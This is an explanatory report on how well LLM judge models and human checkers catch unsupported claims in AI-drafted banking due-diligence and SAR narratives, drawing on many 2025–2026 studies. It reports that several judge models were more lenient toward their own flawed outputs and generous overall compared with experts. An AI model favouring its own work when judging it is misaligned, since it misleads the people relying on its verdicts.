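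Even so, it passed 74 of the 396 summaries with a clear hallucination (19%) and flagged 27 of the 203 sound ones (13%). The method also worked on short business descriptions written from structured data, a task closer to what a bank does, where it raised balanced accuracy from 75% to 85%.

The drawback is that the examples must come from the same source document, so a bank drafting its first narrative about a new customer has no labelled drafts to supply. But it could apply the method to a fixed set of past cases. If staff marked the errors in ten drafts about Harbour Tile, a judge model could use those marks to score the Harbour Tile draft from each later version of the system.

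The same study casts some doubt on the value of splitting a text into claims. With GPT-4o as the judge, the claim-by-claim prompt from Ragas averaged 73% balanced accuracy over four datasets, and a prompt about the whole summary averaged 77%. In 2023, Es and colleagues found a large advantage for splitting. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, but splitting may help stronger models less.

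### A change of wording

Judge models from 2026 do much better if they are prompted with the right question. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) uses 900 answers that three small models gave to general-knowledge questions. A person marked an answer as wrong if it contradicted the reference answer or contained a false specific detail. A second person independently marked 300 of the answers, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.81.

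Seven judge models then marked the same answers. One prompt used a faithfulness test, which counted anything the short reference answer did not support as a hallucination. Another prompt counted only contradictions and false details. The two strongest judges' results, totalled over the three sets of answers, were as follows.

| Judge model | Prompt | Kappa | Wrong answers missed (of 401) | Correct answers flagged (of 499) |
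|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Faithfulness | 0.02 to 0.31 | 4 | 381 |
| GPT-5.4 | Factual correctness | 0.62 to 0.78 | 47 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Faithfulness | 0.69 to 0.74 | 43 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Factual correctness | 0.71 to 0.76 | 58 | 54 |

GPT-5.4 looks like a very poor judge in the first row and a good one in the second. But Valjakka and colleagues measured factual correctness, so they counted it as a mistake when a judge flagged a true detail missing from the reference answer. Many of those flags would be right under a faithfulness test.

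A bank should therefore be wary of copying the prompt with the best kappa. The correctness prompt, like DeepEval's more lenient rule, might well pass the claim that Harbour Tile could not explain its payments.

The third row shows another way that switching judge models can change a faithfulness score. Given the same faithfulness prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 apparently accepted far more additions than GPT-5.4 did.

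Kappas for customer records may also be lower than 0.6 to 0.8. A judge model can use its own knowledge to mark a quiz answer, but it has no knowledge of a private tile importer.

### Related models, long answers and firm conclusions

A bank may want to use the same model to write drafts and to judge them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests whether models favour their own work even when the criteria are objective enough for a program to check, such as "no commas" or whether code passes a test. Among outputs that failed, the paper compares how often a judge wrongly passed its own with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

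On the code tests, most judges were more lenient towards their own output. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. It gave the right verdict on 97% of all the tests, however, so a ratio this large can come from few mistakes. On the simple writing instructions, the bias was smaller and was statistically clear for only two of the twelve judges. A majority vote among five models from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

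Some of this may be inability rather than favouritism, since a model that cannot solve a problem will often fail to notice a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. When Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, only 51% of the examples from earlier studies remained statistically significant. For a bank, a judge from another model family is a sensible precaution either way, because a model that wrote "fifty times" after misplacing a decimal point may misplace it again when it checks the claim.

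Most of the evidence on length is older. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) cites three studies from 2023 and 2024 in which longer answers received higher scores regardless of quality. Another study from 2024 found that formatting and the number of bullet points also influenced scores. Length and formatting are more likely to distort a single score for a whole narrative than a verdict on each claim.

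For due diligence, how a judge treats confident wording probably matters more, because a narrative must not present a suspicion as a fact. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) had three recent models judge 50 reports by AI investigators, partly on whether the reports overstated their conclusions. GPT-6 Sol found overstatement in 70% of them, Grok 4.7 in 72% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28%. Current judges therefore disagree widely about how much certainty the evidence permits, so a bank should give its judge examples of acceptable and unacceptable wording. These results don't show that any of the three models prefers confident text.

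### Five models and 26 payment experts

*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Visa, is the nearest test to a bank's own work. It looked at how models judge written accounts of merchant risk. Card networks assign each merchant a category, such as grocery store or dating service, and some categories have far more fraud and disputed payments than others. Five models described five levels of risk and named three merchant categories for each level, using only the list of category names and no transaction data.

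The same five models then scored all five descriptions out of ten, including their own. The rubric covered accuracy, quality of reasoning, consistency, completeness and practical use. The models did this once with the authors' names visible and once with labels such as "Expert 1". To measure a judge's bias, the researchers compared its score with the average from the other four judges:

Bias(i, j) = s(i, j) − average of s(k, j) over all judges k other than i

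Here s(i, j) is the score that judge i gave to model j's text. Including judge i in the average would pull it towards that judge's own score and, with five judges, shrink the measured bias by a fifth.

Separately, 26 experts in payments and merchant risk scored the same descriptions with the same rubric, without knowing which model had written each one. The table shows how each model scored its own text when the names were visible.

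| Model | Score for its own text | Compared with the other models | Compared with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8.80 | −0.33 | −0.01 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 9.08 | −0.31 | +0.20 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 8.52 | +0.21 | +0.79 |
| Grok 4 | 9.08 | +0.71 | +1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.34 | +0.77 | +1.14 |

Evidently, not every model preferred its own output. Hiding the names reduced the differences in the third column by about a quarter on average and reversed none of them, so the bias does not depend only on a visible name.

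The more useful finding for a bank is that the judges were lenient as a group. Across all 25 pairings of judge and text, they scored an average of 0.46 points higher than the experts. GPT-5.1 looked harsh on its own text compared with the other models, but its scores matched the experts' almost exactly. When bias is measured against the other models, the five judges' biases on any one text always add up to zero, so a panel of equally generous models would appear to have no bias. The leniency was visible only when the judges were compared with human experts.

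Wang and colleagues also compared the models' risk levels with four years of transaction data. The rank correlations ranged from 0.77 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 0.49 for Perplexity Sonar, and all but the lowest were statistically significant. This comparison tests what the models wrote, not how well they judged drafts, so the paper's conclusion that its framework captures real quality is generous. GPT-5.1 came second with the experts but fourth on the transaction data.

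The study also covers only five texts. The researchers report ten independent scoring runs per pairing, but they prompted the judge model to carry out all ten runs itself and report the average and the spread, so the small spreads may not come from ten separate attempts. No judge had to compare a claim with a record. The 0.46 points measure how generously the models marked, and a generous marker could still be good at spotting a wrong amount.

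### Repeated runs and new versions

Because a language model picks its words partly at random, the same request can produce different verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, choose the better of two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that task. Rewording the prompt while keeping its meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. This was a stress test, since the answers were close in quality by design and the judges are no longer current. Numerical scores can also be unstable. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), three identical requests gave three identical scores in only 69% of 312 cases.

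A judge's average score over many texts is steadier than its score for a single text. For *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for the German public sector, researchers had GPT-4o mini score 200 items per task ten times on faithfulness and similar measures. The averages varied little enough to separate strong systems from weak ones, but too much to rank systems with similar scores. A bank can therefore put more trust in a judge's average over 200 drafts than in its score for the Harbour Tile draft.

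Asking a model to score the same draft several times makes the score more stable but not more accurate. If the model is a harsh judge, the average of its scores will be harsh too. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark school essays. On a Portuguese-language exam scored out of 1,000, the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average, even though all 12 had similar correlations with the human scores.

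All five upgrades to the judge in the study also changed how severely it marked, by up to 133 points. A bank whose faithfulness score fell after such an upgrade might blame its drafting system when the cause was the change in the judge.

A bank could easily adopt Sunkavalli's remedies. Between 30 and 100 human-marked essays were enough to correct most of the correctable error in a judge's severity, and re-marking a fixed set of 20 essays revealed four of the five version changes. A compliance team could keep a set of checked narratives for the same purpose and have the judge rescore them whenever the provider updates the model.

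### Figures and long files

Model judges are weakest on some of the errors that matter most in a narrative. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents, most of them in Chinese, and asked models to quote each wrong sentence and name the type of error. The type of error they found hardest to catch required reasoning across the document, such as growth of 10.9% in the text and 5.7% in a later table.

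GPT-4o did best of the models tested. It found 57% of these reasoning errors, but only 28% of its flags were right. People found 44% of the errors, and 85% of their flags were right. The comparison may overstate GPT-4o's ability, because it had also written the errors and helped to filter them.

The models' F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right, fell from 40% to 17% as documents grew from 2,500 words to 50,000. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models that reason before they answer do better. Qwen3-14B scored 43% with reasoning and 27% without. The figures are therefore out of date for a judge of late 2026, but the precautions they suggest are easy to take. A bank can leave arithmetic to an ordinary program and give the judge one claim at a time with the relevant records, instead of a whole file.

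### The sanctions claim again

Even a judge with none of these faults would approve the claim that Maria Lindqvist is on a sanctions list, because the retrieved context contains the alert but not the note that cleared it.

Adding more judges would not help, since five models given the same alert would probably all pass the claim. A person given the same records would probably pass it too, and that would count as agreement in the kappa score. Measuring how many false statements a judge lets through requires comparing it with people who have the full file.

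One partial remedy is to explain the records to the judge. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) tested judges on wrong answers to financial questions. When the stronger judge received a dictionary that defined the data, it rejected all 44 answers that put the wrong label on a figure. Giving the judge the data without the dictionary could make it accept more wrong answers. It passed 28 of 70 wrong answers to vague questions when it had the data alone, but only four when it did not have the data. The researchers had not set out to test this pattern and noticed it afterwards, but a plausible explanation is that a wrong answer seems well supported when its figures appear in the data.

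For Harbour Tile, a dictionary entry might explain that an alert records only that two names are similar, and that a separate note records the outcome. A judge with that entry would have grounds to reject "is on a sanctions list", though it would still have no record that an analyst had cleared her.

The bank could also let the judge search for evidence itself. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), models with search tools looked for false citations in legal documents. GPT-5 found more than 80% of the misquotations and misrepresented rulings, and weaker models found about half. None could reliably detect wrong page numbers, because the correct numbers for many cases are only in paid databases. Similarly, a judge that searched the bank's graph couldn't check claims against Lindqvist's clearance note or the invoices, since neither is in the graph.

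### Work that suits a judge model

Judge models are still useful. According to the review by Malin and colleagues, they are commonly the automatic measure of faithfulness that agrees best with human judgments. They also cost far less than a reviewer's time, so a bank can use them to check every claim in every draft, whereas a compliance team might manage only a sample.

Human checkers make mistakes too. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for hallucinations in news summaries that people had already labelled. Two people rechecked the cases where both models disagreed with the original label, and sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one dataset and 55 of 63 from another. Both reviewers were among the paper's authors and could read the models' explanations, which may have swayed them. They also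 didn't recheck the cases where the models agreed with the label, so they would not have found any error that all three had missed. Still, the result suggests using a model judge as a second reader that points to a particular phrase and gives a reason.

In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), a model judge's ratings of cyberattack explanations agreed with the human consensus at a kappa of 0.58, while the human raters agreed with each other at 0.41. It is easier to agree with a consensus than with another individual rater, so the model was not necessarily a better judge than a person. But its single fixed standard, even if imperfect, might be useful to a team whose reviewers apply different standards.

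A model judge is probably safest to use for comparing two versions of a drafting system, because a judge that is too lenient will usually be too lenient about both. The three models whose ratings of overstatement differed so widely all rated investigators trained for the task as overstating far less than untrained ones. The bank has to use the same judge and prompt throughout, and the judge should not be related to only one of the models being compared.

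Before relying on a judge, a bank can test it by planting errors in a correct draft. *MBABench* (2026) tested its judge this way on financial spreadsheets, and the judge's decisions largely matched those of experts. A compliance team could take a sound narrative, change one digit, reverse the direction of one payment and add a phone call that nobody made, then check whether the judge catches each error. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), which discusses anti-money-laundering work among other high-risk uses, recommends checking judges against human ratings and treating them as "a structured evaluator, not a source of truth".

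A reviewer can also use a judge to choose which drafts to read first. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain an unsupported claim, and the judge performs as FaithJudge did on its hard cases. It would flag about 81 of the faulty drafts and 120 of the sound ones. By starting with those 201 drafts, the reviewer would reach four fifths of the faulty ones after reading a fifth of all the drafts. The other 19 would be among the 799 drafts the judge did not flag, along with any that faithfully repeated a wrong record.

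## How often are the drafts wrong when people check them?

In the best human count from due-diligence work, 12% to 20% of sentences contained an unsupported statement. The count comes from a 2025 study of a system, built on the 2023 model GPT-4, that answered questions about a company an investment fund might buy. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for suspicious activity reports drafted by a 2026 model. In the studies closest to that task, people rated drafts from 1 to 5, which gives an impression of quality but not the number of wrong statements.

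### A fund's questions about a takeover target

An investment fund also calls its checks on a company due diligence, but its purpose differs from a bank's. The fund wants to know what the company is worth and what risks would come with it. The company puts its accounts, contracts, minutes and audits into a shared data room, and the fund's team may have a few weeks to review more than 100,000 documents.

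In *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems*, Martinon, Lorenzo de Brionne and colleagues (2025) tested Alban, an assistant that answers a due-diligence team's questions and already had more than 50 active users. For each question, Alban retrieves the 15 most similar passages, and GPT-4 writes an answer that cites them.

The researchers tested Alban on 300 documents from an IT consultancy they call DataCorp. They worked with experts to write 121 questions: 63 on finance, 34 on IT and 24 on staff. They made 22 of the questions inappropriate for the company to see whether Alban would decline to answer them, but it did not reliably decline.

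The researchers asked every question 20 times, each time in a new conversation, because Alban's answers varied. In an exploratory test, the share of supported sentences for a given question stabilized only after about 20 answers. A bank that runs each test case once will therefore learn something about its system's average performance but little about any one case.

Three of the paper's authors checked a sample of the output. The first marked each item, the second reviewed the marks, and the third settled any remaining disagreement. A sentence failed if it contained anything that did not follow from its cited sources. The researchers had considered checking individual facts, as Ragas does, but people found it extremely laborious to pick out the facts, and language models missed about half of them.

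Depending on the subject, 12% to 20% of sentences contained a hallucination. These sentences were spread across almost all the answers. The average answer had about six sentences, of which roughly one was faulty.

Alban's citations were much more reliable than its sentences. In 99% of cases, the identifier it gave matched a source that the search had returned. A working citation is therefore weak evidence that the source supports the sentence, although a reader can use it to find the source to check.

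One error shows how hard these sentences can be to catch. Alban reported DataCorp's activity rate, an indicator used in its bonus plans, as 69.8% in 2019, with a January peak of 76.6% and an average of 66.5%. All three figures appear in the source, but for 2017. (The researchers altered dates and figures throughout to hide the company's identity.) The sentence the annotators marked as unsupported gives no year. In translation, it reads, "The average rate was 66.5%." A program that searched the source for 66.5% would find it, and a judge model that saw only that sentence would probably pass it. To find the mistake, a reader has to take the year from an earlier sentence and compare it with the source.

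A bank can't simply apply the 12% to 20% range to its own drafts. DataCorp was an acquisition target, not a bank customer, and its file held business documents rather than mainly transfers and alerts. Alban also answered separate questions instead of writing a narrative, and GPT-4 is several generations old.

The researchers' marking rules bias the figure in both directions. They compared each sentence only with the sources it cited, so a sentence could fail even if another retrieved passage supported it. But they also passed polite filler and vague conjecture, which makes Alban look better.

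They also did not measure omissions. They list partial answers among Alban's known faults and warn that these could distort an investment decision, but judging them would have needed very specialised knowledge of the business.

### Close totals, different verdicts

GPT-4o marked the full set of about 1,700 answers and 10,200 sentences, using the same instructions as the people. Its overall rate of supported sentences came within six percentage points of theirs on every subject. It was much too lenient about relevance. People found that only 32% of the IT answers were free of off-topic material, and GPT-4o put the share at about twice that. (This measure is stricter than Ragas' answer relevancy, because a single digression fails the whole answer.)

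For the items that both had marked, Martinon and colleagues compared the actual agreement with the agreement expected by chance. The last column gives the kappa calculated from those two figures.

| Measure | Subject | Items people checked | Chance agreement | Actual agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence supported by its sources | Finance | 140 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| | IT | 141 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
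| | Staff | 139 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Answer free of off-topic material | Finance | 29 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| | IT | 30 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| | Staff | 29 | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.05 |

The judge and the people disagreed about 12% to 21% of individual sentences. Their overall rates were still close because the judge was too lenient on some sentences and too harsh on others, and these mistakes partly cancelled out. A reviewer who relies on the judge to point out faulty sentences could therefore miss some of them and see correct ones flagged.

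The figures from human checks are not very precise either. With 140 sentences, a rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. With 30 answers, the 32% for relevance has a margin of about 17 points, so the true share of fully relevant IT answers could be from 15% to 49%.

### Correcting a judge with a human-checked sample

A bank can afford far fewer verdicts from people than from a judge model. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a way to use both. The judge scores everything, people check a random sample, and the gap between them on that sample becomes a correction to the judge's overall rate:

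estimate = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)

The first sum is over the N sentences that only the judge scored, and the second is over the n sentences that people also checked. f(x) is the judge's verdict on a sentence (1 for supported, 0 for unsupported), and y is the people's verdict.

Suppose a judge model passes 95% of 4,000 sentences. On a further 200 that people also check, the judge passes 94% and the people pass 86%. The judge's pass rate is 8 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole batch is also 8 points lower, at 87%. This raises the estimated number of unsupported sentences in the batch from 200 to about 520.

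The human sample alone would have given 86%, which is almost the same. What PPI offers is a smaller margin of error, and that depends on how often the judge and the people disagree about individual sentences:

margin = 1.96 · √(σ_f²/N + σ_d²/n)

Here σ_f² is the variance of the judge's verdicts and σ_d² is the variance of the differences, f(x) − y. Suppose that, of the 200 sentences people checked, the judge passed 18 that they rejected and rejected two that they passed. The margin is then 4.3 points, compared with 4.8 for the human sample alone. People would have to check about 250 sentences to get the same margin without the judge, so its 4,000 extra verdicts narrow the margin about as much as 50 more human ones would.

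Having the judge score 40,000 sentences instead would hardly reduce the uncertainty. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, which shrinks only if people check more sentences or the judge's scores match theirs more often.

Martinon and colleagues gained even less from using GPT-4o as a judge. On finance, its 3,985 verdicts about whether sentences were supported added the equivalent of 16 human checks to the 140 that people had made. On staff questions, 2,408 verdicts added the equivalent of 23 human checks, and on IT, 3,799 verdicts added the equivalent of less than one. For relevance, the judge added the equivalent of three human checks on finance and none on the other two subjects. The version of PPI they used limits the harm from a poor judge by multiplying its verdicts by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. If the judge is useless, the weight falls towards 0 and the estimate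 relies mostly on the human sample.

They then simulated better judges, with the same numbers of human and machine verdicts as in the finance test. A judge would have to agree with people on 93% of sentences to cut the margin from 7 points to 4. With that judge, 140 human checks would be as informative as 375. They point out that writing a good enough prompt for such a judge can take longer than another session of checking by hand.

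*The RAT* (2026) reports a similarly disappointing result for general-knowledge questions. The researchers started with 200 samples that people had checked and added verdicts from GPT-4o mini. The judge wrongly passed so many failures that even a large number of its verdicts could not replace a modest amount of human checking. Both judges date from 2024, and a stronger one with a well-tested prompt should be more useful. A bank can test this with little extra work, because it can measure the agreement rate on the same sample it needs for the correction.

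The accuracy of the correction depends on how the sample is chosen. If reviewers check only the drafts that the judge has flagged, the gap they find will not apply to the other drafts. PPI assumes a simple random sample. Martinon and colleagues instead grouped similar sentences and picked three from each group, which covers the range of topics well, but they name a related method that would suit their design better.

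PPI also can't correct for errors that the human checkers had no way to detect. If the bank's checkers had only the retrieved context for Harbour Tile, they and the judge would both pass the sanctions claim, so the correction would be zero. PPI also estimates an error rate for the whole batch, so it doesn't identify which sentences are wrong.

### Six investigators and a rating of 3.06

Naik and colleagues worked with actual SAR narratives. The models they prompted directly wrote coherent drafts for simple, highly structured cases, but became unreliable when a case had several subjects, overlapping types of crime and a long transaction history. The models produced drafts quickly, but investigators had to check and correct them so thoroughly that using them saved no time overall, though the paper gives no timings. The hallucination rates it cites, above 20% to 30%, come from other research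 on language models, not from a count of errors in these drafts.

*Our Explorations with AI Narrative Generation*, an undated account by Hummingbird, which sells SAR software, describes the same result from a trial of ChatGPT on made-up cases. To see how this can happen, suppose a draft saves an investigator 40 minutes of writing and contains 25 claims. If finding and comparing the record for each claim takes a minute and a half, checking takes 37.5 minutes. The investigator saves only two and a half minutes overall, and rewriting a single claim uses that up.

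Naik and colleagues built Co-Investigator AI in response. Its separate components identify the type of crime, analyse the transactions, write the draft and check it. Six experienced investigators from a financial technology company rated its drafts and components from 1 to 5. They gave narrative completeness an average of 3.52 and efficiency, meaning the time a draft would save, an average of 3.06.

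The paper turns these ratings into percentages by dividing them by five, and concludes that the drafts are 70% complete and save around 61% of investigators' time. This conversion is a mistake, because a draft that every investigator gave the lowest possible rating would still count as saving 20% of their time. The investigators rated the time saved at 3.06, which is about the midpoint of the 1-to-5 scale, and nobody reports having measured the time.

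The ratings are more useful for comparing parts of the system. Location-based anomaly detection scored 5.00, while financial transaction analysis scored 3.50, the lowest of the seven analytical components. That is a concern for SAR narratives, which depend on the dates and amounts of individual transactions. The paper's term for the 5.00 is "perfect accuracy", but the score comes from six people giving top marks, not from a count of right and wrong alerts.

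The paper does not give the number of drafts, so it is hard to put a margin of error on any of these averages. It also has no ratings of human-written narratives, so we can't tell whether investigators would rate their colleagues' work higher or lower than 3.52.

### Twenty alerts at a Singapore bank

OCBC, a bank in Singapore, uses a language model to explain alerts about money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. A classifier first uses 280 features to score each customer, such as the number of people who have sent them money in the past 180 days. A second program calculates how much each feature raised or lowered the score, which is called the feature's SHAP value. The language model receives the ten largest contributions and writes a short explanation for the analyst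 reviewing the alert. The explanations stay inside the bank, so they don't have to meet as high a standard as a SAR narrative.

The researchers tested three open models from 2025 on 20 alerts. Independent evaluators rated each explanation from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it.

| Average rating | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.20 | 3.65 | 2.55 |
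| Fit with known mule behaviour | 3.50 | 3.35 | 2.75 |
| Completeness | 2.90 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
| Readiness for use in a write-up | 3.35 | 3.35 | 2.60 |

The most common errors included SHAP values that were exaggerated, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misreadings of the ratio of money coming in to money going out. A SHAP value measures how much a feature contributed to a model's prediction, so writing 3.4 instead of 0.34 makes a minor feature look decisive but does not misstate the customer's payments. A misread ratio would probably do more damage in a SAR narrative, because it describes what the customer did.

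The bank chose GPT-OSS-120B, which was also the fastest. It gave 2.8 reasons for suspicion per alert on average, compared with 3.35 for Qwen and 3.55 for Gemma. Some of its lead in accuracy over Qwen may come from writing less, because a shorter explanation has less room for errors. Its lower rating for completeness is consistent with this.

Like an average faithfulness score, an average of 4.20 can come from very different sets of drafts. The average would be 4.20 if 16 of the 20 explanations scored 5 and the other four scored 1, which would mean a fifth of them were badly wrong. It would also be 4.20 if 16 scored 4 and four scored 5, in which case most would have a small flaw but none would be dangerous.

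All 20 alerts also concerned confirmed money mules, so any explanation that argued for suspicion reached the right conclusion, even if its details were wrong. The test can't show what the models write about innocent customers whom the classifier flags by mistake, and a persuasive but wrong account does the most harm in those cases. In December 2025, analysts found that about 11% of the alerts they reviewed were mistaken.

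The other 89%, the paper's main result, is how often the classifier picked out a real mule, up from 61% under the bank's older rules. It does not measure the quality of the explanations. The analysts said the explanations made alerts easier to assess, but the paper gives no figures for time saved or errors found.

A correct alert can come with a faulty explanation. In one published example, the model wrote that "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and suggested that someone might be using established accounts for crime. The classifier's most influential feature is the number of days since the customer's birth, so the model may well have mistaken a 32-year-old person's age for a long banking history. This is a guess, because the example doesn't include the customer's data. The analyst confirmed the alert, but that was a judgment about the customer rather than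 the model's explanation.

### Evidence from 2026

Human checks remain rare in this field. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation. Three reported evidence from people or about users. One assessed 500 automated investigations of credit-card fraud, another compared a model with reviewers, and the third tested how 750 people responded to explanations of phishing warnings. None of the three counted errors in SAR narratives. Gabani also reviewed Co-Investigator AI, but lists it among the systems that still need controlled tests of how they affect reviewers. The review covers work up to May 2026, and one person did all the classifying.

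Automatic checks are easier to find. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, used mainly synthetic data to test models that explain money-laundering alerts. With ordinary retrieval, 17% of the sentences cited evidence that did not contain the people or figures they mentioned. That is within Alban's range of 12% to 20%, but this may be a coincidence, because Torres and colleagues used a different test and report no human raters. Nie and colleagues also report only automatic scores for their system's answers.

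Two studies from late 2026 give some idea of how current models perform on related work. *AMLBench* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on tracing the transfers in 24 real cases of money laundering through cryptocurrencies. On average, its searches found 84.73% of the transfers in a case, and they found every transfer in 14 of the 24 cases. At that average rate, the system would find about 12 of the 14 Harbour Tile transfers, and a narrative based on those 12 would give the wrong total.

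The model then left some of the relevant transfers it had found out of its final answer, keeping an average of 68.76%. This is probably less serious than it sounds. In one case it dropped 193 relevant transfers, but 192 of them had a value of zero, and an investigator might have dropped those too. *AMLBench* asks for a list of transfers rather than a narrative, so it measures omissions before the writing stage. It is still the most direct evidence that a leading model of 2026 can miss relevant transactions in a real laundering case.

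*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on data analysis tasks with several stages, where some of the evidence turns out to be invalid and the agent should not act on it. Experts audited 60 pieces of work by 11 agents, without knowing which agent had done each one. At 47% of the points where the evidence was invalid, the written report relied on it anyway. The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 61%. Ratings from three judge models matched the experts' only moderately and gave differing values for this rate, so the paper reports the experts' figures.

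These tasks tested restraint, and ordinary customer files will contain fewer such traps. They will still contain some, such as sanctions alerts that an analyst has cleared and profiles that have since been replaced. The result suggests that giving a current model Lindqvist's clearance note would help but might not keep the alert out of the draft.

### One wrong claim in a hundred

Studies usually report errors per claim or per sentence, while a bank files whole narratives. If a draft contains k claims and each has the same independent probability p of being wrong, the share of drafts with at least one error is

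1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For drafts with 25 claims, this gives:

| Claims that are wrong | Average errors per draft | Drafts with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1% | 0.25 | 22% |
| 5% | 1.25 | 72% |
| 12% | 3 | 96% |
| 20% | 5 | 99.6% |

If a system gets 99% of its claims right, more than a fifth of its 25-sentence drafts would still need a correction. Keeping faulty drafts down to one in twenty would require no more than about one wrong claim in 500. At Alban's rates, nearly every draft of that length would contain a hallucination.

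Errors in real drafts tend to cluster because a misread source table or a confusion between two customers can make several claims wrong. The true share of faulty drafts may therefore be lower than the table suggests. When people check a sample, a bank should count the faulty drafts directly rather than estimate the number from an average.

Drafts can also contain errors even when a sample of their claims has none. Suppose a bank checks 300 claims and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the bank can't rule out a rate just below 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which is that after n checks without an error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

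The 300 claims might come from 12 drafts of 25 claims each. Even if all 12 drafts were clean, 22% of the system's drafts could still be faulty, which is also the figure in the table for a 1% error rate. Similarly, if all 20 explanations in the OCBC test had been flawless, about 14% of all explanations could still contain an error. To show that no more than one claim in 500 is wrong, a bank would need to check about 1,500 claims and find no errors.

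Comparing two systems takes even more work. If a change to the drafting system cut the error rate from 2% to 1%, people would have to check about 2,300 claims from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Few compliance teams can check about 4,600 claims by hand each time somebody edits a prompt, which is the best argument for making a judge model good enough to use with PPI.

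These estimates assume that checkers notice every error in the claims they check. In the test on financial documents by He and colleagues, people found only 44% of the planted errors that required reasoning across a document. If a bank's checkers did no better and found no errors in 300 claims, the true error rate could still be about 2.3%, and more than 40% of the drafts could contain at least one error.

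## Which changes to the drafting system reduce the errors?

Ordinary software can fill in a draft's figures, and requiring every claim to cite a record makes invented claims easier to spot. Together these changes could remove the fifty-fold multiple and the failed explanation from the Harbour Tile draft. The sanctions claim and the missing invoices are harder to fix, because changing the writing step can't supply a record that the search didn't find.

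### A better model

The simplest change is to use a model that keeps more closely to its documents. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, August 2026) tests one part of that skill, which is whether a model reports that information is missing. Its 204 questions are about a figure that the document does not contain, with material placed at the beginning, middle and end of a long input. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, Kimi K2.6 94.6%, GLM-5.1 87.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its score may not be comparable.

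These good results suggest that a bank could eliminate many inventions by choosing its model carefully. But the questions are directly about the missing figure, whereas the investigator in the Harbour Tile case asked why the activity might be suspicious, and the model brought up the failed explanation unprompted.

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe a broader test from Google DeepMind. Each model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words) and must write a long answer using only that document. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, then decide whether the answer is grounded, meaning that the document supports every claim that needs support. One unsupported claim fails the whole answer, and so does an evasive reply. These were some of the scores in December 2025:

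| Model | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |

Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored below its predecessor despite having the best overall score across the four FACTS tests. A bank should therefore retest its drafting system before switching to a new version. The ranking should be read with some caution because the two models that acted as judges also placed second and third.

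The scores make the answers look less accurate than they are, because a single wrong claim fails the whole answer. If each answer had 25 claims and errors were independent, a failure rate of 26% would require only about 1.2% of claims to be wrong. The judges also make mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with people's on 320 answers, and the published percentages imply the following counts.

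| Judge model | Grounded answers it wrongly failed (of 252) | Ungrounded answers it wrongly passed (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 69 | 22 |

A program that passed every answer would have agreed with the human raters 79% of the time, more often than either judge did. On average, the judges passed 78% of the grounded answers, so a model that never made an unsupported claim might score only about 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% may therefore be close to the highest score possible on the test, although the judges' error rates could vary with the model being tested.

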